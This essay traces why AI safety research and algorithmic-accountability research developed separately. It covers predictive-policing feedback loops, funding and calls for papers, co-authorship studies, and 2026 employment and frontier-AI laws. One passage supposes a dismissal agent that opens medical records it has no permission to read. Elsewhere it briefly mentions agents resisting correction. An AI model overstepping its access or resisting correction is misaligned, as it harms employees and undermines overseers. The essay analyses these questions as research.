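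Profit may not justify exploring a small community. If only 20 people applied each year, the same trial would take five years, with an expected cost of about $4,500 and an expected benefit of about $1,800 in today's money. A shorter trial would cost less but teach the bank less. A bank that perfectly maximises its long-term profit can therefore keep refusing a small group of good borrowers. The agent formalism explains why the bank does this, but showing that the small group is worse off requires a comparison between groups.

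### "Simply output a recommendation"

Russell and colleagues write that AI research had concentrated for about twenty years on building intelligent agents, "systems that perceive and act in some environment". This describes their field rather than limiting the agenda's scope, and the words would fit a program that reads a loan application and refuses it. They mention prediction only in passing, in the part on long-term verification, where they list "powerful prediction systems" and theorem-provers among systems that the standard agent formalism does not easily describe. They hope for a theory that could show such systems cannot take certain kinds of action. Credit-scoring systems also make predictions, but they are probably not the kind Russell and colleagues meant by "powerful".

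Amodei and colleagues are more explicit. They give three trends that make preventing accidents more important: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. On autonomy, they write that systems that "simply output a recommendation", such as speech systems, usually have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas machines that control industrial processes can cause harms that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. They add that safety problems can exist without any of the three trends.

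The reasoning is presumably that a person can catch mistakes in a recommendation before it has any effect. This works well for the example of dictating a message, because the speaker knows what she said, sees the wrong word on the screen and can quickly correct it.

A judge who is given a risk score does not know whether the defendant would reoffend, so she cannot tell a wrong score from a right one. If she jails him because of the score, he cannot show that it was wrong by staying out of trouble. Suppose a tool wrongly rates 2,000 people as dangerous, and judges overrule one in five of those ratings by intuition. The other 1,600 people are still harmed by the mistake, even though the software had no direct control over anyone.

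The person between an automated system and the people it affects may also lack the authority to intervene. Whittaker and colleagues write that front-line staff in such systems become "mere intermediaries" who pass on decisions they cannot alter. They describe how Arkansas began using software to decide how much home care disabled people received. A nurse had allotted Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, 56 hours a week. In 2016 an assessor used the new software, which allotted her 32. Hundreds of other people had similar cuts, with no meaningful opportunity to contest them. Lawyers eventually won a ruling that the program was erroneous and unconstitutional.

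Houston's school district used a vendor's software to help decide which teachers to promote or dismiss, and no district employee could explain or reproduce the results. Officials who cannot tell why a teacher scored badly have no basis for overruling the score, even if they have the power to.

Amodei and colleagues could answer that more autonomy would have made all these systems worse. That seems true, since a risk score that automatically kept people in jail would be more dangerous than one that a judge reads. Their remark holds up as a comparison between degrees of autonomy, but it is a poor guide to which systems deserve study, because a system's autonomy is a weak indicator of how many people it affects or whether anyone can recognise its mistakes.

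### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing is a harder test, because the recommendations affect the data that later recommendations depend on. The best-known American product, PredPol, predicts where crime will happen the next day, and police send extra patrols to the "hotspots". Its published formula, which comes from the study of earthquake aftershocks, gives the expected rate of crime in an area at time t as

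λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, the sum covers earlier recorded crimes, each at time tᵢ, θ sets how strongly one crime raises the forecast, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. With θ = 0.5 and ω = 0.1 per day, a crime recorded yesterday adds about 0.045 to the expected rate, and one recorded a month ago adds about 0.0025. The formula has no term for race or income, and PredPol's founders described it as race-neutral. It also has no term for crimes the police did not record.

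Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran the predictive policing formula on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug use happened by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. For each day of 2011, they noted where the formula would have sent patrols. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although both groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

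They then simulated the feedback. Whenever the formula selected an area for patrol, they increased the crimes recorded there by 20 percent and added the extra crimes to the next day's data. The predicted rate in the targeted areas rose increasingly far above the rate elsewhere.

The Oakland study was a simulation, and its 20 percent figure was an assumption. PredPol replied, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol's founders later did their own research in Los Angeles and found that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts had chosen the hotspots, The Markup (2021) reports. This finding is relevant to whether police should replace their analysts with software, but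 both could be sending patrols to the wrong places.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained the mechanism with a model simple enough to solve. An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to that area and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the probability that the officer is sent there.

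If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every share is equally likely, so one of the two areas ends up with at least 90 percent of the patrols one time in five.

If the crime rates in two areas differ even slightly, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rates are 10 percent in area A and 11 percent in area B, so B should get about 52 percent of the patrols. But the odds that the next recorded crime comes from B are always 1.1 times the current odds of a patrol there, so B's share rises until A gets none.

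This result is about the very long run. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, it would typically take about 800 years of daily patrols for B to get twice as many as A. The loop is much faster when the crime rates are further apart or the model discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated a version that had a 1 percent chance of dropping each record each day, using the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. The busier one should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but within 1,000 days it was getting nearly all of them.

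Reports from residents greatly weaken the feedback, because residents can call the police from places where no officer is patrolling. Ensign and colleagues stress that such reports cannot entirely remove it. But when reports and discoveries have equal weight, their formula gives the busier part of Oakland about 60 percent of the patrols, only three percentage points too many. The danger depends heavily on the type of crime, because people report burglaries and stolen cars, whereas the police find most drug offences themselves. PredPol's reply therefore has some force, though the company also concedes that the feedback exists.

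Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the data that goes into the prediction software, without changing the software itself. The more often officers visit an area, the larger the share of their discoveries the police leave out. Suppose two areas have equal crime, and officers make 900 visits to one and 100 to the other, discovering a crime on every tenth visit. The records show 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. If the police drop 90 percent of the first area's records and 10 percent of the second's, nine remain in each. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares, though the results from PredPol's formula stayed noisy. The method assumes that discoveries and reports both reflect the true crime rate, so it may fail if residents of one area distrust the police and rarely call them.

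PredPol only recommends where to patrol, and an officer is free to go somewhere else. But this human check fails, because to see that the forecast is wrong, she would have to know about crimes in places where no officer went, and she has the same incomplete records as the software.

PredPol doesn't fit the safety researchers' picture of an agent either. Nobody rewarded it for sending patrols anywhere, so researchers can't measure a gap between its reward and what people want. But its output affects what police do, which changes the city's records and therefore its later output. Ensign and colleagues took their urn model of PredPol from theory that is also used in reinforcement learning. They write that the same feedback problem arises in lending, hiring, college admissions and the prediction of reoffending, wherever a decision determines what the software learns next. Three of them, Friedler,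 Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, had earlier developed the repair for biased classifiers that Friedler presented at the first FAT/ML workshop.

### Agendas on either side

Most later agendas dealt with either automated decision systems or intelligent agents, but not both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2014 technical agenda, which Russell and colleagues cited, had already dealt only with agents and did not cover systems that only score people. In it, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein asked how to design highly capable agents that reason reliably, how to keep them correctable if the designers have made a mistake, and how to give them the right goals.

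In 2018 safety researchers at DeepMind divided their field into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it while it runs). Their examples were mostly agents, but the scheme also applies to a system that decides loan applications for a bank. Making profit its sole objective would be a fault of specification, applications from an unfamiliar neighbourhood would test its robustness, and a report on who gets refused would be a form of assurance. However, the scheme is meant for engineers and does not give refused applicants a right to see that report.

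The same year, the AI Now Institute proposed Algorithmic Impact Assessments, in which a public agency would disclose its automated decision systems, give outside researchers access to them and invite public comment. New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018 created a task force on the systems that city agencies use. The task force had to recommend how residents could ask for an explanation of a decision, and how agencies could find out whether a system harmed some groups more than others. The law covered software that makes decisions and software that only assists officials, for example with a recommendation.

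Some systems covered by these policies have objectives in the safety researchers' sense. Whittaker and colleagues describe an algorithm that Boston's school district used to choose new school starting times. It optimised for pupils' health, cheaper bus schedules and racial equity. It did not account for parents with children at two schools and jobs with fixed hours, who would have had to rearrange their days or pay for childcare. After a public backlash the district dropped the plan, and the superintendent resigned.

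The objective of the school district's timetabling algorithm omitted something that people cared about. Amodei and colleagues would recognise the result as a negative side effect. They suggested that an agent could avoid such effects by learning what the people around it want, but thought practical systems of this kind were a long way off. Whittaker and colleagues would have had the district ask the parents before setting the algorithm's goals. That is clearly the better method for a school timetable, but it would be less practical for a robot that meets a new obstacle every few seconds.

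### Language models that choose whom to dismiss

By 2026 a manager could ask a language model to read personnel files, rank the staff and draft the dismissal letters. A program that does this is an agent, because it takes a series of actions toward a goal, and also an automated decision system, because the result is a decision about people. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* cites a report that one in four managers use AI "often or all the time" to help decide which employees to cut. It also describes a complaint by Meta employees alleging that the company's AI tools had "disproportionately selected" people who had taken medical leave, but does not specify what kind of tools they were.

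The usual tests in AI safety and algorithmic accountability could each miss a problem that the other would catch. Suppose a company has an agent choose 50 of its 1,000 employees to dismiss, and 100 of the 1,000 have taken medical leave. If 15 of the 50 come from that group, its dismissal rate is 15 percent, against about 4 percent for everyone else. Comparing the groups would reveal this disparity, but not whether the agent had opened medical records it had no permission to read. A safety evaluator who reviewed the agent's actions would find that intrusion, but might pass an agent that produced the same list from attendance data without opening the records.

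Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. Its definition of an automated decision system, quoted in National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, includes any computation that issues "a score, classification, or recommendation" to assist or replace human judgement and materially affects people. Existing state law goes further. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, a system counts as "high-risk" even if it only assists decisions with serious effects on matters such as credit, housing or criminal justice. The most serious category therefore includes COMPAS and similar software, although these systems only make recommendations.

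Under SB 947, an employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone by relying solely on such a system. European data protection law has a similar rule, which, as Kroll notes, lets people demand that important decisions about them not be made "solely by automated processing". California's legislature anticipated that a company might try to evade such a rule by having a manager click "approve". National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that when an employer relies "primarily" on the software, a person must corroborate the decision from the underlying information or from other evidence, such as witness interviews. If the software reports chronic absence and the file shows that the employee was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the result.

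This addresses the weakness of the 2016 remark more directly than a simple demand for human involvement, because the reviewer must have information as well as authority. But the reviewer looks at one employee at a time, and each of the 15 people in the example might have something on file that seems to support dismissal, perhaps low sales in the months after they returned. Whittaker and colleagues had observed that discrimination by such systems often shows up only as a pattern across many cases. SB 947 also forbids employers to use the software to break civil rights law, but an employee who sees only her own data will find such a pattern hard to prove. The act covers only discipline and dismissal, so it does not apply to the hiring filter, which a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered.

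Illinois instead regulated large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, becoming the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk and updating it every year. The text the Illinois General Assembly (2026) considered in May defines such a risk partly by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

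The Illinois act regulates companies that make powerful models, while the California act regulates employers that use software on their staff. The harms that concerned each legislature closely match the old split between agents and decision systems, but the acts' coverage does not follow it exactly. Illinois covers a model above 10²⁶ operations even if it only answers questions, and California covers an agent of any size that dismisses people. California has both kinds of law, since it already required safety protocols for frontier models before it passed SB 947.

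Illinois did borrow one idea, the audit, from accountability researchers, who had wanted it mainly to find discrimination and other harm to individuals. Illinois is the first state to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which is about catastrophes. If a California employer used such a developer's model to choose the 50 people, the developer's auditor would have no duty to look at the list. The employer's reviewer could corroborate all 50 names without comparing the two dismissal rates.

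## How far the documents fixed each field's scope

The safety and accountability documents had few subjects in common, and researchers still disagree about whether biased decisions belong to AI safety. The documents may have caused this division by steering people and money towards the problems they listed, or they may have recorded a division that already existed. Both can be partly true, since a list that only describes current research can contribute to the division once a funder uses it to allocate money.

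If a document caused a boundary, researchers should have worked on both sides of it beforehand and moved apart afterwards, and some of them should refer to the document. If it recorded an existing boundary, earlier workshops and research should already show one. For example, if the share of safety researchers' papers that dealt with discrimination fell from 5 percent in 2014 to 1 percent in 2018, that would suggest that the safety agendas had an effect, whereas 1 percent in both years would suggest that they had little. Neither of the two large studies of the literature makes such a comparison, so much of the evidence comes from the timing and wording of grants and calls for papers.

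### The 2015 grants

The case that the documents had a causal effect is strongest for funding. After the San Juan conference, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell, the institute soon called for proposals and published a research priorities document with the call to show applicants what it had in mind. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. In the institute's summer 2015 announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk said he had committed his money because leading AI researchers were saying that AI safety was important. The open letter therefore probably brought in money, although Musk had signed it himself and the institute had an interest in presenting it as influential.

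Nearly 300 teams applied, and the institute chose 37. It put the total at about $7 million in the announcement, but the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later page, gives $6.5 million. Sorted by their main subject, the grants were:

| Main subject | Grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Giving systems the right goals or values | 8 | Learning preferences from people's behaviour; planning software that avoids harmful side effects |
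| Making systems reliable and secure | 8 | Proofs about software; detecting unfamiliar data |
| Law, economics, weapons and professional ethics | 7 | Liability for harm; tax policy in an automated economy |
| Controlling agents that are highly capable or modify themselves | 5 | Agents that accept correction; agents that police other agents |
| Forecasting and strategy for advanced AI | 5 | Nick Bostrom's research centre; models of how people might build superintelligence |
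| Training and meetings | 3 | A summer programme for gifted high school students |
| Explaining decisions | 1 | Robots that answer questions about their choices |

Several projects could go in more than one row, but none is about discrimination or mentions it in its summary. Two come close to accountability. Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when an autonomous system breaks the law or causes harm, and Manuela Veloso worked on systems that explain their actions and recommendations. Their main examples were shopping assistants, cars and service robots, rather than software that scores people. Credit scoring appears in Benjamin Rubinstein's security project as a setting where people have an incentive to "game the system". Loan applicants are therefore possible attackers in that project, rather than possible victims as they were at the FAT/ML workshops.

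The institute did not publish the applications it rejected, so it is hard to know why it awarded no grant on discrimination. Nobody may have proposed one, or the reviewers may have disliked the proposals. Chance could also explain it. If ten of the 300 applications had been about discrimination and the reviewers had chosen winners at random, there would have been about a 26 percent chance that none of the ten won. The institute had not ruled the subject out, since it had invited applicants to suggest topics missing from its survey. But a researcher studying biased classifiers would have found little in the list to encourage an application.

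The wording of the winning proposals shows some influence from the letter and the priorities document. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began a technical abstract by citing the priorities document, and three other project summaries contain the letter's phrase "robust and beneficial". But applicants often borrow a funder's words, and Fallenstein had already co-written an agenda on much the same problems in 2014, so that grant continued existing research. Similarly, Heather Roff, who had commented on the priorities, received a grant to study human control of weapons, which she already worked on.

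The grants also show that *Concrete Problems* recorded a good deal of research already under way. Funders had paid for work on at least three of its five problems a year before it appeared. Daniel Weld wanted planning software to avoid "unintended, harmful side-effects". Paul Christiano, later one of the paper's authors, proposed to study how a person could oversee a system in areas too complex for that person to reason about unaided. Thomas Dietterich, Percy Liang and Brian Ziebart had projects on systems that meet conditions unlike those in their training data.

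The 2015 priorities may have influenced the 2016 paper through the projects they helped get funded. If so, the influence was selective, since the grants also covered jobs, weapons and liability, all of which Amodei and colleagues left out.

### Open Philanthropy's focus

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that it would make the potential risks of AI a major priority that year. It was placing a larger "bet" on this cause than on any other, though not necessarily in money. *Concrete Problems* came out a month later, so its publication cannot explain the decision. Open Philanthropy could have influenced the paper, because four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation.

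In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy expresses interest in technical research that could reduce "the risk of accidents" and in work on strategy and policy. The 2016 paper also uses the word "accidents", but Open Philanthropy's page is undated, so it is unclear which used it first. The page also mentions misuse and harmful effects on society, so it covers a wider range of causes than the paper.

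Open Philanthropy's page has a much higher threshold for severity, though, because it is about risks that could plausibly become global catastrophes. A health score that ranks Black patients too low may fit the definition of an accident but would not meet this threshold. Even if Amodei and colleagues had included fairness as a sixth problem, Open Philanthropy would probably still not have funded it under this heading. The size of the possible harm limited what it funded more than the definition of an accident did.

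The organisations also shared staff. Daniel Dewey co-wrote the 2015 priorities, helped the Future of Life Institute run its grant competition, and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. His judgement could have shaped all three even without a published list, so it is difficult to separate the document's influence from his own. The document could still reach people he had never met, including most of the 300 applicants.

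### Calls for papers

The accountability researchers got their own conference, FAT*, in February 2018. Its call for papers lists 21 topics, seven each under fairness, accountability and transparency. They include formal definitions of discrimination, explanations of an algorithm's outputs, and methods for auditing. None of the 21 is about reward functions, exploration, accidents or human control over agents.

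This scope was older than the agenda documents and was passed down mainly through calls for papers. The organisers of the first FAT/ML workshop raised five questions in 2014, and the 2018 list includes all of them except whether a classifier stays accurate once people know how it works. The conference chairs acknowledged borrowing liberally from the calls for five other events, including the 2017 FAT/ML workshop. They did not mention the FAT/ML principles, the ACM statement or AI Now.

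The call also shows that one document's stated exclusions did not always carry over to another. The FAT/ML principles had left out privacy and the ethics of experiments on users because others covered them, but the conference's list includes both, as "Privacy of user data" and "ethical autonomous and A/B testing". The list omits labour, a main theme of both AI Now reports. The conference's scope therefore matched neither the narrowest nor the broadest of the accountability agendas.

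The list changed little at first. ACM FAT* opened its call for the 2019 conference with almost the same text. The older FAT/ML workshop, in its 2018 call, still cited the fears of policymakers, regulators and advocates, much as the 2014 organisers had cited the White House review.

On the safety side, the nearest counterpart is the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, which offered money instead of publication. It covered a broader range of subjects, including law, economics and weapons, while the FAT* conference covered a broader range of methods, with separate groups of reviewers for user studies, audits, and law and social science. Both calls covered explanations, as Veloso's grant shows. Neither formally excluded the other field, and the conference chairs wrote that their list was not "all-inclusive" and invited uncertain authors to contact them. But an author studying safe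 exploration would have had no obvious reason to send a paper to FAT*, because a general machine learning conference had many more experts on reinforcement learning.

### Who writes with whom

A study of authorship can show whether the two groups work together, regardless of the scope set in their documents. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Their "ethics" category roughly corresponds to algorithmic accountability but is broader.

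Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords divided by the number of all matching keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A score of 1 counts as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. By this measure, 44.6 percent of the papers were pure safety, 45.9 percent pure ethics and 9.5 percent mixed.

Their main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations took place within one of the two communities. Random choice between groups of the sizes they report would give only about half, so the separation is substantial. But this figure doesn't show how many authors were in the middle. Of the authors in the network, which includes only those with at least two papers, 51 percent were mixed.

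The published percentages suggest what happened to these people. Of the collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5 percent were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. For every collaboration across the divide, there were therefore

0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 within safety, and 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics.

That makes 4.92 collaborations out of 5.92, or 83.1 percent, which exactly matches the published total, so the calculation can't include a third group. Roytburg and Miller almost certainly either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. They describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, but that description fits, at best, fewer than half the authors in the network.

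A safety researcher counts as "mixed" if their paper contains even one incidental word from the ethics list, so the share of mixed authors probably overstates how many people do serious work in both fields. The 83.1 percent likewise overstates how isolated the fields are.

Other results suggest a real but modest distance between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were linked, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled at random. But only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics were linked, so ethics authors were less likely to be connected to each other than to safety authors. Over seven steps, the difference between the communities was no longer statistically significant.

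They also emphasise how much the links between the communities depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the communities. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few authors with many collaborators would connect almost any two groups.

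The study is weaker evidence about what caused the divide. Its data begin in 2020, four years after *Concrete Problems*, so they cannot show whether the groups had been closer before. Roytburg and Miller also took their safety keywords partly from surveys that consider the 2016 paper's five problems, so their results cannot independently confirm that the field follows that list. Their ethics keywords include data privacy, job automation and meaningful human control. The 2015 safety priorities covered all three, so that document would probably count as a mixed paper.

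By 2025, researchers who wanted to define AI safety started from the five problems of 2016, not the longer list of 2015. The 2016 document may have influenced what people call safety more than what they study.

Conference calls for papers probably mattered less for safety than for accountability. FAccT, as FAT* is now called, published 814 of the 6,442 papers in the sample. The closest venue to a safety conference was SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, which published 112. Even if all 112 were pure safety papers, 96 percent of pure safety papers appeared elsewhere, mostly in venues whose organisers had no particular agenda for safety.

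### A wider safety literature

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) studied the content of safety research rather than its social network. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed papers on 1 November 2023, then followed citations from eleven influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*. They kept 383 of 2,783 candidates and sorted them by the risks each paper addressed.

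The most common risk was noise and outliers, such as wrong training labels that make a classifier fail. The second most common was a lack of monitoring, which includes privacy violations and models that nobody can interpret. Misspecified systems, weak control, unsafe exploration, attacks and changing data followed. The smallest category, undesirable behaviour, contained the work on agents that resist correction and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

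This field is considerably wider than the scope of either safety agenda. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) left privacy, security and transparency to others, but all three appear in the review as ordinary parts of safety research. Researchers evidently did not feel bound by the paper's exclusions.

The breadth the review found depends partly on its search terms, though. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Statisticians were making methods robust to outliers long before the first AI safety agenda, so this search would find many papers on noise. To limit this, they kept only papers that cited a clear need for safe AI as their motivation. They did not search for "fair" or "discrimination", and they excluded work confined to one application, so an audit of a hiring filter could be left out for both reasons. The review can show that safety research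 extends well beyond existential risk, but not how much of it deals with discrimination.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's findings on timing also don't establish whether *Concrete Problems* contributed to the growth in papers. The number of papers grew from 2016, the year it was published, but deep learning was spreading through industry in the same period, and they think this explains part of the growth.

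They observe that earlier research on training agents safely mainly responded to technical and computational difficulties in reinforcement learning, while recent studies of the same kind explicitly aim to align a machine's rewards with human goals. One would expect this difference if agendas had changed how researchers justify their work more than the work itself. It is also compatible with a real change in method, since learning a reward from human feedback became common over the same years.

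The two studies are compatible, because a literature can cover many kinds of risk while its authors collaborate mainly with people who share their vocabulary.

### Official mandates

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute will concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

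Officials disagreed with the press about whether this was a change. *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (McKeon, 2025) reported that the institute would "drop its focus" on these subjects, which implies that it had one. Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, insisted it had focused on security from the start. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025). He was in effect claiming that the institute's scope had not changed, and he had an obvious reason to say so.

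The new mandate leaves bias to others for much the same reason that *Concrete Problems* gave for leaving out fairness. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department were addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. The strength of this reason depends on how well that other work covers bias. The institute tests advanced models in cooperation with the companies that build them, and Kyle did not describe a similar role for the Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias. If an advanced model treated some groups worse than others, the institute's staff would be best placed to discover it, but they would be working on other problems.

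In other respects the mandate differs greatly from the 2016 paper. All the government's main examples are deliberate misuse, which Amodei and colleagues had also set aside. A mandate derived from their agenda would have started with accidents. Kyle mentioned in both texts that risks might come "from the models themselves", but he cited the *International AI Safety Report* for this. His own reasons for the new name were national security, crime and public expectations. Fortune compared his announcement with recent arguments against being risk-averse about AI. The politics of early 2025 explain the change better than a research agenda from nine years earlier.

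The AI Now Institute (2025), which began with a focus on inequality and labour, responded by criticising the government institute's partnership with a defence laboratory. It warned that using advanced AI for national security could threaten that security, because the systems are vulnerable to cyberattack.

International reports have also changed their scope. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a section on bias under the heading of malfunctions, beside sections on reliability and loss of control, so Roytburg and Miller are unfair to cite it when they complain that such reports largely neglect bias and fairness. None of the six agenda documents had put discrimination and loss of control in the same category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concentrates on a narrower set of emerging risks and no longer has a separate section on bias, though it still covers the labour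 market. If the early agendas had fixed the scope of such reports, bias should have been missing from the 2025 edition as well.

### People and topics that crossed the boundary

The people behind the documents had ties across the two fields. Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich, who both signed the published open letter, contributed to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. So did Ed Felten, a speaker at the first FAT/ML workshop, and Deborah Raji, who with Roel Dobbe had criticised *Concrete Problems*. One of the 2015 safety grants paid for a meeting on AI and the future of work, whose organiser, Moshe Vardi, planned to approach ACM's US policy body. That body issued its statement on algorithms before the meeting was due to take place. These ties do not prove influence, but they make it unlikely that either field left problems out because it did not know about the other.

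Safety researchers also supported the work they excluded from their agendas. Amodei and colleagues endorsed research on fairness and privacy in 2016, and Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the endorsement almost word for word in 2021. These endorsements were easy to give because they came without money or staff. They do show that the researchers did not mean to discourage work on these subjects, though a student could still reasonably conclude that someone else should study them.

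Several organisations later took up problems missing from their first lists. The Future of Life Institute included explanation and auditing in the Asilomar Principles, and ACM's European committee warned in 2025 about agents that escape human control. AI Now had added safety and critical infrastructure to its research areas by 2017. These changes took one to eight years, which suggests the early documents served more as starting points than as lasting limits.

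The six themes that Amodei and colleagues set aside provide a rough test of how much an exclusion mattered. They treated all six alike, as valuable work that others were doing. If this had fixed the field's scope, all six should have stayed outside it. Roytburg and Miller's keyword lists show where researchers placed the same themes nine years later:

| Theme set aside in 2016 | Place in the 2025 keyword lists |
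|---|---|
| Privacy | Ethics |
| Fairness | Ethics |
| Policy | Ethics, as "AI governance" and "AI regulation" |
| Abuse | Safety, as "AI misuse" |
| Security | Mostly safety, as "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", but not traditional cybersecurity |
| Transparency | Both |

Two authors chose these keywords, with advice from two other researchers, so the placements are one informed opinion. The placement of policy is especially doubtful, since Open Philanthropy had included policy in its work on AI risk from the beginning. Even so, misuse and much of security clearly moved into AI safety, and Schulman and Steinhardt, who had co-written the 2016 paper, helped to move them in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Fairness did not move, although the 2016 paper had excluded it in the same terms, so the exclusion alone cannot explain the difference. Fairness already had a workshop series in 2016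 and soon had a conference with its own reviewers, so researchers could pursue it outside AI safety.
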